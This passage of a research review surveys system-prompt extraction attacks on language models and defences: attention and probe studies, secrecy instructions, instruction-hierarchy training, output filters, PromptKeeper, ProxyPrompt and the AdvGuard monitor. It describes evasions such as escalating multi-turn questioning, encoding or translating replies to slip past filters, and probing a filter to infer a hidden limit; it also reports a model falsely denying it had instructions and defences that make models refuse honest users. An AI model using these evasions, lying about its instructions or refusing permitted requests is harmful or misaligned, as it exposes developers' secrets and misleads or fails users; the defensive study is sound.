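where A_def is the average attention that the reply gives to the tokens of the secrecy instruction, and A_adv is the average it gives to the user's message. The ratio tended to be lower when the prompt leaked than when the model refused, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. They call this attention drift.

They traced the difference through the attention calculation. The activations of the two groups of tokens were about equally strong. A gap appeared once the model scored how well each token matched what it was about to write, and it grew when the model turned those scores ℓ into weights:

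a_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The exponential magnifies small differences in score. On Mistral-7B, 8.7 percent of the tokens in the user's messages scored zero or above, compared with 5.8 percent of those in the secrecy instructions, and their average score was also slightly higher (0.62 against 0.52).

This evidence is correlational. Low attention to the secrecy instruction might cause the leak, or both might follow from an earlier processing step. Yang and colleagues built a defence that raises attention to the instruction, but they also trained it to produce refusals, so its results can't isolate the effect of attention.

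### Predicting a leak before the first word

A model's internal state can be used to predict, before it starts replying, whether it is likely to leak its system prompt. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired 212 system prompts with 44 extraction messages, sampled several replies to each pair, and labelled the pair susceptible if any reply leaked the prompt, including in translated or encoded form. A linear probe on the last input token predicted susceptibility with an AUROC above 0.9 on all three open models they probed. It did nearly as well on system prompts and attacks it had not been trained on.

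Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, found a similar signal without access to activations. They appended a sentence announcing disclosure to the input and measured the probability the model assigned to each word of that sentence. On 11 models, these probabilities separated extraction attempts from ordinary questions with an AUROC of at least 0.94. The labels marked all attempts, whether or not they succeeded, so the study did not test whether the probabilities predict a leak.

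They also ran the most direct intervention on extraction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took only extraction attempts, averaged the activations of those that leaked and those that did not, and subtracted to get a leakage direction v. They then changed the activation while the model ran:

h′ = h + αv

Without steering, replies recovered an average of 0.53 of the system prompt for extraction attempts and 0.18 for ordinary questions, measured by Rouge-L recall. Steering with positive α generally raised recall, and negative α lowered it. The direction therefore influences how much of the prompt this model leaks. A drop in recall is harder to interpret than a rise, because garbled text would also recover less of the prompt.

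All of these attempts were single messages. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) follows AI agents through successive calls to a model and finds that a leak can be detected just before it happens, but that the signal in earlier calls is mixed and noisy.

### Whether the findings apply to hidden instructions

The harmfulness results are the least likely to transfer. Serpa and colleagues point out that a leaked system prompt need not be harmful in content, and that it is valuable to an attacker because it holds privileged information. Nothing in the bookshop conversation resembles a request for a weapon, so a harmfulness probe would probably give low scores to all four messages, as it would to an honest customer's messages. If a direct request for the prompt also starts in a harmless region of the activations, keeping them there can't explain why the attack works.

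Refusal is a better candidate for what earlier turns change. Zhao and colleagues showed that a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, so refusal doesn't require a harmfulness signal. A refusal based on a system prompt instruction may therefore use the same direction as a trained refusal to help with a weapon. None of the studies above tested this by removing the refusal direction from a model whose only reason to refuse was a secrecy instruction.

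Researchers found attention drift and the leakage direction in extraction attempts, so applying them here requires no such leap. How they change over several turns is untested. A growing history could draw attention away from the secrecy instruction, as harmless reasoning seems to dilute refusal. Or it could have little effect, if the relevant attention heads attend to the instruction wherever it appears. Gradual leaks complicate the question further, since the bookshop's assistant had disclosed part of the rule by turn 2, before anyone asked for the text.

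Researchers could settle much of this with one experiment. They would put a random code in an open-weight model's system prompt, instruct the model to keep the code secret, and end every conversation with the same request, worded to make sense without the earlier turns.

| What comes before the final request | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| Harmless turns on another subject, equally long | The effect of length alone |
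| Escalating turns | The effect of their content |
| Escalating turns, with no secrecy instruction in the prompt | Whether the signals depend on that instruction |

Researchers would record the refusal direction, the leakage direction and the attention to the secrecy instruction at every turn to see which of them changes before a leak. They would then restore the refusal signal to its baseline level on the final turn of the escalating conversation, without changing the text. Pushing the signal past its baseline would prove little, since a strong enough push would probably make the model refuse anything. As a control, they would make a random change of equal size.

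If the code then leaked no more often than at baseline, the earlier turns would have worked by weakening refusal. If it still leaked more often, the next step would be to block attention to the model's earlier replies to test whether their text was responsible.

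## Instructions and training that tell the model to keep the secret

Developers who rent a model through a company's service can change only the text around the conversation, so they can't repair a weakened refusal signal inside the model. They usually add sentences or formatting that make a refusal more likely. The model's maker can also train it to refuse, or to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. Nearly all of these defences still rely on the model to withhold the system prompt.

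### What a developer can add to the prompt

The simplest addition is a line that forbids disclosure. Without one, a model often has no reason to treat its instructions as secret.

A reminder repeats instructions close to the user's message. Researchers call this the sandwich defence, but use the name for different arrangements. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) repeated the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message. Das and colleagues put safety instructions before and after the system prompt itself. Agarwal and colleagues placed the user's message between a description of the assistant's role and its task guidelines, with no mention of secrecy. A result for one arrangement is therefore weak evidence about the others.

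Tags mark where the instructions, the documents and the user's message begin and end. They are meant to help the model tell the developer's text from the user's, but they aren't instructions to keep anything secret.

A developer can also describe known extraction techniques and tell the model to refuse when it recognises one. This is an attempt to fix mismatched generalisation, since the model might otherwise refuse direct requests but comply with those that use translations, tables or role play. *PSM* instead uses a program to search for protective text that reduces leakage without changing how the model does its ordinary work.

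### The Salesforce defence tests

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven defences against their two-message attack, in which the attacker claims in the second message that the model forgot to supply the hidden text. The table shows the average share of replies that leaked hidden text at each turn.

| Defence | Closed models, turn 1 | Closed models, turn 2 | Open models, turn 1 | Open models, turn 2 |
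|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 82.2% | 18.9% | 92.7% |
| Two worked examples of the task | 18.7% | 73.6% | 36.5% | 82.5% |
| Secrecy instruction | 11.5% | 32.0% | 18.5% | 97.3% |
| Task instructions and user's message in separate turns | 11.9% | 74.7% | 14.5% | 85.3% |
| User's message between role and guidelines | 7.6% | 76.2% | 9.8% | 95.5% |
| Tags | 22.6% | 85.6% | 21.0% | 97.5% |
| The five defences above together | 3.5% | 30.2% | 4.3% | 93.7% |
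| Replies in a fixed data format | 4.1% | 67.8% | 7.3% | 64.5% |
| Query rewriting | 0.3% | 49.8% | 1.3% | 84.8% |
| All seven together | 0.0% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 59.8% |

(These are the paper's printed averages. Its results for individual models give averages that differ by up to about eight points. For the secrecy instruction on closed models at turn 2, they average about 40 percent instead of 32. The same single defences still come out best on closed models at each turn.)

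On closed models, the secrecy instruction was the best single defence at turn 2. It called the instructions and documents confidential and gave the model a polite refusal to use. Leakage at turn 2 averaged 32 percent with this defence, but results varied widely by model. Leakage fell from 99.9 to 3.5 percent on GPT-4, from 84.6 to 0.5 percent on GPT-3.5 and from 69.9 to 8.5 percent on Claude 2.1. It barely changed on Gemini, and Cohere's two Command models still leaked at least 90 percent of the time. All three open models leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it.

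Similarly, Das and colleagues found that a secrecy instruction stopped their attacks on GPT-4 but not on the small open model Gemma-2. A likely reason is that some makers had trained their models to give such instructions more weight, although neither study tested this.

Tags increased leakage on average. On Claude 2.1, they raised it from 69.9 to 92.5 percent at turn 2, perhaps because clear labels also make the instructions easier to find and copy. The worked examples increased leakage at turn 1, partly because Agarwal and colleagues counted a leaked example as a leak.

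The 5.3 percent leak rate that remained after all seven defences came mostly from Gemini and the two Command models, which each leaked between 9 and 10 percent of the time at turn 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 did not leak. The attack was fixed in advance, so the figure doesn't show how the defences would hold against an attacker who learned about them and changed tactics.

The secrecy instruction added 43 tokens to each query, and the first five defences together added 383. Query rewriting added only 58, but it slowed the application because a second model has to process every message first.

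### Query rewriting

In query rewriting, a cheaper model rephrases the user's message before the main model receives it. Agarwal and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to turn each message into a concise question about the assistant's field, such as finance or medicine.

This worked almost perfectly at turn 1 because the attack message combined an ordinary question with an unrelated request, and the rewriter kept only the question. At turn 2 the message contained only the complaint and the request, so the rewriter often just paraphrased them, and the main model received a politer version of the same attack.

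An escalating conversation would probably get past this defence more easily. The bookshop user asks about returns in every message, so a rewriter that keeps questions about the shop has nothing to remove.

Rewriting can also damage honest messages. In one sample, the rewriter turned a question about computational biology into a phrase that was no longer a question. The rewriter in this test received only the latest message, so a short follow-up that relied on an earlier reply could lose its meaning.

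### Training a small model to refuse

Agarwal and colleagues also trained phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to answer extraction attempts with a polite refusal. They used more than 1,300 attempts, some written by GPT-4 and others taken from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. The training cost less than $200.

The training didn't help. With no other defence, the trained model leaked in 28.6 percent of first replies and 97.2 percent of second replies, compared with 26.2 and 95.5 percent for the original. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small, or that the attack looked too harmless for the model to recognise it as an attack. The second explanation would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

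With the prompt-level defences in place, the original phi-3-mini and the trained version both leaked in at most 0.2 percent of replies. Since the original did as well as the trained version, the low rate is due to the added text and whatever training Microsoft had already given the model. Phi-3-mini is also an exception to the poor results for open models in the table.

### The JustAsk tests on newer models

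Zheng and colleagues tested prompt-level defences on four models from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model's system prompt had either no protection, one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration details, or about 2,500 characters describing the attack techniques and a refusal to use against them. They ran their extraction agent, JustAsk, and measured the semantic similarity between the extracted and true prompts.

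| Model | No protection | Plain prohibition | Attack descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain prohibition lowered average similarity by 6.0 percent, and the attack descriptions lowered it by 18.4 percent. Claude's score was 0.016 higher with the prohibition, but that difference is probably noise. The paper gives only one score for each model and condition, and when Zheng and colleagues ran the same agent three times on each of six other models, the standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 0.09.

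The attack descriptions listed the same techniques that the agent could use, and a developer would rarely know an attacker's methods so well. Zheng and colleagues call the 18.4 percent reduction the practical upper bound for this kind of defence, but testing one text on four models can't establish that, because a different text might do better.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that attackers could still extract substantial information, because every similarity score stayed above 0.5. This is doubtful, because they had built the test prompts partly from the models' descriptions of themselves. An earlier version of the test included planted secrets such as API keys, which they dropped partly because extracting them proved impractical. These models may therefore protect a specific secret much better than the similarity scores suggest.

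### Why the two studies look so different

In the Salesforce tests by Agarwal and colleagues, a secrecy instruction cut leakage by more than half on closed models. In the JustAsk tests by Zheng and colleagues, it lowered the average similarity score by only 6 percent. Much of the gap could come from the measures, because the Salesforce tests counted leaks, while the similarity score stays high even when the model reveals little.

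Suppose a full leak scores 0.95 for similarity and a generic self-description scores 0.60. If a defence reduces full leaks from 80 to 30 percent of attempts, a 63 percent drop, the average similarity falls only 20 percent, from 0.88 to about 0.71.

Li and colleagues observed the same effect when they scored one defence both ways. Adding a secrecy instruction to chatbots cut the share of key terms recovered by direct requests from 13.4 to 2.7 percent, a drop of 80 percent. Semantic similarity fell only from 54.1 to 49.4 out of 100, or 9 percent. The benefit also depended on the attack. With the instruction in place, a stronger attack recovered 14.8 percent of the key terms, down from 24.9, and two weak ones recovered slightly more than before.

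The attacks also differed. The Salesforce attack openly asked for the text twice, which is the kind of request a secrecy instruction describes. JustAsk could switch techniques and mostly obtained descriptions of the prompt. A model might obey a ban on sharing its configuration and still explain what it tries to do for users.

The models were also about two years apart. Verbatim extractions were rare in the 41-model survey, which suggests that the newer models already avoid quoting their prompts. If so, there is less quoting for a prohibition to prevent. Neither study varied the measure, attacker and models separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. For a developer protecting a specific secret, the results that count leaks or key terms are more relevant than the similarity scores.

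### Ranking instructions by source

A secrecy instruction works only if the model gives it more weight than the user's request. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to do this and called the approach an instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues report that the original order put system messages first, then user messages, then the results of tools such as a web search. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system and the user.

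Guo and colleagues express the rule in terms of sets of acceptable replies. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and take the roles in order of rank. Role i's instructions allow the set C_i, and the model updates:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if at least one reply is in both sets

B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only when it is compatible with every higher-ranking one. In the bookshop, the secrecy instruction rules out any reply that reveals the rule on store credit. The assistant should still follow the request for a guide to returns, because it can write a useful guide without the secret conditions. Completing the row in full would reveal those conditions, so the assistant should ignore that request.

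But the formula depends on the model knowing which replies would reveal the rule. At turn 2, the assistant mentioned in its table that a lost receipt sometimes leads to store credit. Ranking the instructions doesn't determine whether that is already a disclosure. A model could rank them perfectly and still disclose the rule in pieces that each seem too small to matter.

The instruction hierarchy also does not protect a prompt whose developer never asked for secrecy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats extraction as a hierarchy failure only when the model's behaviour conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.

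Other work from 2026 makes the ranking more detailed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which give ten pairs that the model must rank correctly. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives conversation history its own rank, below the system prompt and the user's current message. Under this ranking, an earlier disclosure in an escalating conversation does not permit the model to disclose more. But a model may not apply its ranking reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can internally give too much weight to the user's request, which resembles the attention drift that Yang and colleagues found in prompt leaks.

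### Training against an adaptive attacker

Hierarchy training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. If every training example that mentions a password calls for a refusal, a model can score well by refusing whenever the word appears. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built the IH-Challenge training set to avoid this. Its tasks are simple, such as hiding a PIN or the system message. A short program checks each reply, so the model can't earn a reward by persuading a judge. Some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as a question about a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and the model fails these if it refuses.

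A second model, which has no safety training, plays the attacker. It writes a message, tests it on the model in training and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tests. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the program's verdicts on those answers become its rewards. As the model in training improves, the attacker has to find harder messages.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. Its average score for following the hierarchy on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. On multi-turn conversations that people had written to attack earlier OpenAI models, its score for conflicts between developer and user rose from 83 to 95 percent. This result comes closest to testing an escalating conversation, but the conversations were fixed in advance and covered many kinds of conflict besides secrecy.

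The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success, and let them revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52, compared with 33). An automated attacker succeeded more often the longer it was trained against the finished model.

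Training also changed how useful prompt-level defences were. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. On the trained model, such additions improved robustness less and reduced general ability more, and some made the model both less robust and less capable. A reminder that helped an older model may therefore be a poor choice for its successor.

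### Declining to reveal a prompt and denying that it exists

A model can protect its prompt by saying that it can't share its instructions, or by claiming that it has none. Agarwal et al. and Zheng et al. both wrote refusals of the first type for their defences. These refusals reveal at most that a prompt exists, which an attacker would usually assume anyway.

Models sometimes deny having the text even when they haven't been instructed to. In a sample reply from the Salesforce tests, GPT-3.5 falsely claimed that the input had not included the instructions and documents. The scoring treated this the same as an honest refusal because neither leaked anything. A developer who tracks only leaks could therefore end up with an assistant that misleads its users.

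The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and in a conflict the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the one with higher authority. A developer's secrecy instruction outranks a user's request for the prompt, so the model should decline. To follow the spirit of the instruction, the model should also withhold a close paraphrase or a completed table row, even if the developer had forbidden only quotation.

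Denying that a system prompt exists is harder to justify than declining to reveal it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, lists a rule against lying at the level of user authority, which makes it a default rather than a hard rule that neither users nor developers can override. The ranking alone therefore doesn't settle whether a model should obey a developer who orders it to claim that it has no instructions. But a developer who only wants secrecy doesn't need to give that order, since declining protects the text equally well.

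### The cost in refused questions

Agarwal et al. and Zheng et al. measured leaks or similarity, but not how often their defences made a model refuse a legitimate question. The wording of the defences suggests that they could cause such refusals. The Salesforce instruction described documents as confidential even though the assistant was supposed to use them in its answers. The attack descriptions in the JustAsk test covered requests for translations, role play and particular formats, which honest users make every day.

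Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured this kind of cost for harmful requests. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F is the share of safe ones, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

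d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, c, measures the model's overall tendency not to refuse.

More explicit prompts lowered c but barely changed d′. Average c was 0.506 with vague wording, 0.435 with explicit wording, and 0.363 with explicit wording plus a default for doubtful cases. The corresponding d′ averages were 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. A model with exactly these averages would go from refusing about 75 percent of unsafe requests and 4.6 percent of safe ones to refusing about 80 percent and 5.8 percent. With stricter wording, the model refuses more unsafe requests mainly because it refuses more requests of every kind.

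None of these requests concerned hidden prompts, and the three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered only 28 to 30 each. But if secrecy instructions work the same way, they are poorly suited to escalating conversations. An honest customer could have sent any of the bookshop user's first three messages, so on those messages alone d′ would be close to zero. A stricter instruction would then make the assistant refuse honest customers about as often as attackers.

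Hierarchy training can do better, because it can reward the model for answering as well as for refusing. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalised needless refusals, the average score for following the hierarchy rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent. But the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and helpfulness on sensitive conversations from 77.3 to 61.3 percent. Including those tasks therefore avoided the extra refusals with almost no loss of robustness. The full training did lower the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on everyday questions, from 71 to 66 percent.

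A developer can also reduce this drawback by forbidding less. The bookshop's prompt tells the assistant to inform customers about the 30-day limit, then forbids it to reveal any of its instructions. A model that took the ban literally would refuse to state the returns policy. If the ban covered only the conditions for store credit without a receipt, that conflict would disappear, and the model would have a clearer test to apply when a customer asks for a guide.

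## Filters, monitors and keeping secrets out of the prompt

A secrecy instruction protects a prompt only if the model follows it. Developers can add software that works either way, by checking the user's messages before they reach the model or the replies before they reach the user. They can also replace the prompt with something that is useless to copy, or keep anything valuable out of the prompt so that a leak does little harm.

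### Classifiers for single messages

A message classifier gives each message a risk score and blocks any message above a threshold. Prompt Guard 2, a small free classifier from Meta, and the open-source toolkit LLM Guard both work this way. Nayan and colleagues tested them on extraction messages mixed with harmless ones. Prompt Guard 2 caught about 95 percent or more of the messages from the attack by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, but only about 35 percent of those from LeakAgent, a program trained by reinforcement learning to write extraction messages. LLM Guard caught about 71 percent of the LeakAgent messages.

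An attacker needs only a few messages that get past the filter. In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) collected 193 extraction messages and kept those that Prompt Guard 2 classed as harmless. With these alone, they recovered at least 90 percent of the wording of all 88 test prompts from two Llama models.

*Proxy Barrier* describes a different check, in which a second model's only task is to repeat the user's message. If an instruction in the message makes the repetition fail, the software blocks the message. The paper reports that the defence was up to 98.8 percent effective. But a question about returns contains no such instruction, so the bookshop user's first three messages would probably pass.

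### Filters that compare the reply with the prompt

An output filter blocks a reply that overlaps too much with the system prompt. In the version Zhuang and colleagues tested, the user gets an empty reply if the model's answer shares any run of five tokens with the prompt. The filter protected 42.8 percent of the 264 combinations of model and prompt they tried, meaning that no sentence of the prompt came out in the same or equivalent words.

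The filter did worst on the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B. Attacks on that model recovered nearly all the wording of 70 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the task, compared with 0 to 20 percent on the smallest model. Larger models are better at following an instruction to disguise the text, for instance by encoding it, and disguised text shares no run of tokens with the original. An ordinary paraphrase also gets past the filter, as in the earlier voucher example, which reveals the bookshop's rule without repeating five words of it in a row.

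The filter also blocked legitimate replies. On maths questions, where the system prompts contained worked examples, accuracy fell to 38 percent of its former level on the 70-billion-parameter model and to 5 percent on the 8-billion one, probably because correct answers reused phrases from the examples. The bookshop would have a similar problem, because its prompt contains the public returns policy that the assistant is supposed to state. Checking replies only against the secret rule would mostly avoid this.

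A filter can compare meanings instead of words, but its results then depend on the embedding model it uses. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tested a filter whose embedding model was trained mainly on English text. An attacker could get past it by having the language model answer in French, because the filter then scored the reply as unrelated to the English prompt.

A filter can reveal information by blocking a reply. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. They had the assistant state one guessed limit after another, while a filter blocked any reply that seemed to leak the prompt. The filter let wrong guesses through until they came close to 100, so the blocked replies revealed the number. The same kind of search could reveal the bookshop's £20 limit.

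### PromptKeeper's statistical test

PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues built, doesn't compare the reply with the prompt at all. It tests whether the model would have been likely to write the same reply without the prompt. For a reply of n tokens w₁ to w_n, it computes the average log-probability

M = (1/n) Σ log P( w_t | S, u, w₁, …, w_(t−1) )

where S is the system prompt and u is the user's message. Before deployment, the developer collects one sample of replies written with the prompt and another written without it, and records how M is distributed in each. For a new reply, PromptKeeper takes the ratio

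Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

where each g is how common that value of M is in the sample. A low ratio means that the reply resembles one written without the prompt, and the user receives it. If the ratio is high, PromptKeeper discards the reply and has the model answer again under a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only generic instructions. The user gets an ordinary-looking answer either way, which removes the telltale silence.

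On Llama-3.1-8B, replies to openly hostile messages had an average similarity to the true prompt of 91.0, out of a maximum of 100. PromptKeeper lowered this to 73.1. Replies to the same messages scored 73.2 when the model had no system prompt, so the defence removed essentially all the leakage that the measure could detect.

The second attack, which is closer to an escalating conversation, asks ordinary questions about what the assistant does and reconstructs the prompt from the answers. PromptKeeper reduced the reconstruction's similarity to the real prompt from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 when there was no prompt. That removed about three quarters of the detectable leakage on this model, and about three fifths on Mistral-7B. PromptKeeper checks each reply separately, so an attacker could still combine several answers that each reveal a little.

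At the setting used in most experiments, the test would also replace most ordinary answers that draw on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues set it to let through only 5 percent of "leaking" replies, but their sample of such replies consists of answers to everyday questions written with the prompt. They report that the answers still followed the prompt well, and that looser settings improved this further and reduced protection only slightly.

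PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply. The company that runs a model has these probabilities, but a developer who rents a closed model usually doesn't. The developer also has to prepare the two samples again for each new system prompt, which is slow for applications that assemble a different prompt for every question.

### Replacing the prompt with a proxy

ProxyPrompt gives the model nothing readable to repeat. Each token of ordinary text enters a model as a list of numbers, and the defence replaces the system prompt with lists that don't correspond to any words. A program adjusts these numbers, called φ here, to make the following sum as small as possible:

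(1/N) Σ L( reply to qᵢ under S, reply to qᵢ under φ ) + L( reply to a request for the prompt, decoy )

L measures how much two replies differ, and q₁ to q_N are typical questions for the application. The first term keeps the assistant's behaviour the same. The second trains it to answer a request for its instructions with an unrelated sentence the developer chose.

In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, this defence protected 94.7 percent of the 264 combinations. The other 14 leaked the general purpose of a classification task but none of its detailed instructions. Without the second term, the defence protected 81.1 percent. Performance on the intended tasks stayed between 93 and 101 percent of the original. The main tests used single messages, but the paper reports that the defence also held in a smaller test with several rounds.

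A proxy hides only the wording of a rule, so a customer could still learn about the store credit by watching what the bookshop's assistant does or by asking it to explain. A proxy could also lose a rule. Zhuang and colleagues used 100 typical questions for each prompt, and if none of the bookshop's questions involved a lost receipt, the first term would do nothing to preserve the rule about it.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model would need the provider to offer it as a service.

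### A comparison on realistic prompts

Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper and two methods related to ProxyPrompt, called PromptObfuscation and SysVec, on 50 system prompts collected from public sources. They sent 200 extraction messages to each model and about 5,000 honest questions in total. A language model scored leakage and usability from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more leakage or better usability.

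| Defence | Llama-2-7B, leakage | Llama-2-7B, usability | Llama-3.1-8B, leakage | Llama-3.1-8B, usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of protective text | 5.37–6.08 | 7.11–7.63 | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 3.99 | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 4.34 | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 3.98 | 1.11 | 4.36 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, PromptKeeper leaked about as much as the best protective text and was less usable. Jiang and colleagues had found that it blocked nearly all leaks from hostile messages on the same model, so the result seems to depend heavily on the prompts and attacks. Yang and colleagues suggest that PromptKeeper works when honest replies have similar probabilities, and that replies to open-ended requests vary too much for it to work well.

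The two replacement methods leaked very little but lost much of the prompt's usefulness. The proposed reason is that a limited set of example questions can't cover everything a realistic prompt does. That fits the bookshop's problem with lost receipts, and it suggests that ProxyPrompt's high task scores may be partly due to testing on narrow tasks such as sorting sentences. Yang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because their paper introduces a rival defence that keeps the prompt's text. Their table also omits an undefended model, so we can't tell from it how much leakage each method prevented.

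### How AdvGuard links messages together

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues presented in October 2026, is a conversation-level monitor. It uses only the user's messages, not the system prompt or the model's replies, so it works with closed models. Each message goes through up to three stages.

1. A classifier scores the message alone. If the score is above 0.8, AdvGuard blocks the message.
2. An embedding model compares the message with the earlier ones in the session. AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier message if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which Nayan and colleagues set from 10,000 harmless messages. Over time, the links form groups.
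3. If a group has at least 30 messages and is unusually well connected, a second classifier examines the pattern of its links. If it judges the group hostile, AdvGuard refuses further messages in that session.

The score of a group C is the sum of the similarities w on its links:

s_C = Σ w

In an example with invented similarities, the second of the bookshop user's four messages links to the first with a similarity of 0.62, the third to the second with 0.58, and the fourth to the second with 0.66. The score is 0.62 + 0.58 + 0.66 = 1.86.

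Each message links to at most one earlier message, so a group of n messages has n − 1 links. An attacker who rephrases the same request 30 times, with an average similarity of 0.80, produces 29 links and a score of 23.2. The number of messages affects the score much more than their exact similarity does. An honest customer who sends 30 messages about one lost parcel, with an average similarity of 0.70, would also get a high score, 20.3.

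AdvGuard uses Grubbs' test, a standard check for outliers, to decide which groups are unusual. The test measures how far the highest score is above the average, relative to the spread of all the scores. It needs several groups, so it would have nothing to compare in a session where every message belonged to one group.

The third stage takes into account how the links are arranged, which the sum ignores. Four links of 0.80 add up to 3.20 whether each message follows from the last or all four go back to the same message. Neither pattern is hostile in itself. The classifier, a graph convolutional network, was trained on labelled examples to recognise arrangements typical of attacks. Its input consists of the similarities and the pattern of connections, without the text. On one collection of real conversations, adding it to the outlier test cut false positives from 6.7 to 3.2 percent.

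### Results on mixed streams

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on messages from four extraction attacks mixed with five collections of harmless ones. It caught between 91.14 and 100 percent of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the harmless ones. In streams that contained real multi-turn conversations, it caught every attack message and wrongly flagged between 1.34 and 3.42 percent of the harmless ones. When the researchers mixed all four attacks into such streams at once, it caught between 98 and 99.1 percent of the attack messages and wrongly flagged between 0.10 and 3.40 percent of the harmless ones.

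The contrast with Prompt Guard 2's 35 percent recall on LeakAgent overstates the value of looking across messages. Prompt Guard 2 was built to detect prompt injection and jailbreaks, and Nayan and colleagues used it as released, but they trained AdvGuard on extraction attempts. To check that AdvGuard had not just memorised particular attacks, they left one of the four attacks out of the training data and tested on it. The graph classifier still caught at least 99.9 percent.

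They also put AdvGuard between two automated attacks and four models. Without a defence, the attacks recovered exact copies of 73 to 95 percent of the prompts. With AdvGuard, they recovered at most 1 percent, about the same as with PromptKeeper. The models were small open ones that leak their prompts readily, including GPT-2 from 2019. Model size doesn't affect the detection rates, because AdvGuard doesn't examine the replies. But attacks can succeed against such models with crude messages, so these tests may not include the subtler ones needed against a well-guarded model.

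### Short conversations

The graph stage starts only when a group has at least 30 messages. The bookshop conversation has four, and the longest extraction described in the survey of 41 models had 11 turns. Nayan and colleagues varied this minimum in one representative test.

| Minimum size of group | Attack messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 2.8% |
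| 15 | 71.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 98.0% | 0.0% |

Lowering the minimum to suit short conversations would therefore sacrifice much of the accuracy, at least without retraining the classifier.

AdvGuard depends on its first stage until a group reaches 30 messages, and the paper reports two very different results for that stage alone. It caught 95 to 99.7 percent of attack messages in one experiment. In another it caught 69 percent, and on one set of conversations it flagged 18.3 percent of harmless messages. The experiments used different messages, but the paper does not reconcile the results. Many of the attack messages in the first experiment, including those from the Salesforce study, asked openly for the prompt, whereas a question about how returns work would presumably score low.

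The test streams also differed from an escalating conversation. One message in ten was an attack from a published collection, shuffled among harmless messages from other sources, such as school maths problems and film reviews. Attack messages in such a stream resemble one another and little else, which makes them easy to group. In the bookshop, by contrast, the hostile messages are about returns, like those of honest customers. The streams that contained real conversations had the same weakness, because their hostile messages still came from the attack collections and did not develop from the conversation. Three of these streams had more than 8,000 messages each, far more than one customer would send.

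Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection. They also exclude attackers who spread their messages over several accounts, and all their test messages were in English. Nobody has tested AdvGuard on complete conversations of five or ten turns in which every message looks ordinary, so it is unknown how often it would stop one.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

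A monitor's false positive rate matters more as attacks become rarer. Suppose that an application receives 10,000 messages and one of them is hostile. At 1.34 percent, one of the rates measured on streams with real conversations, AdvGuard would wrongly flag

9,999 × 0.0134 ≈ 134

messages. Even if it also caught the hostile one, only one alarm in 135 would be real, or 0.7 percent. In general, if π is the share of messages that are hostile, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

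share of alarms that are real = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

If one message in ten were hostile, as in the tests, 89 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. At the false-alarm rates given above for streams with real conversations, which range from 0.10 to 3.42 percent, the application with one hostile message would have between about 10 and 342 false alarms.

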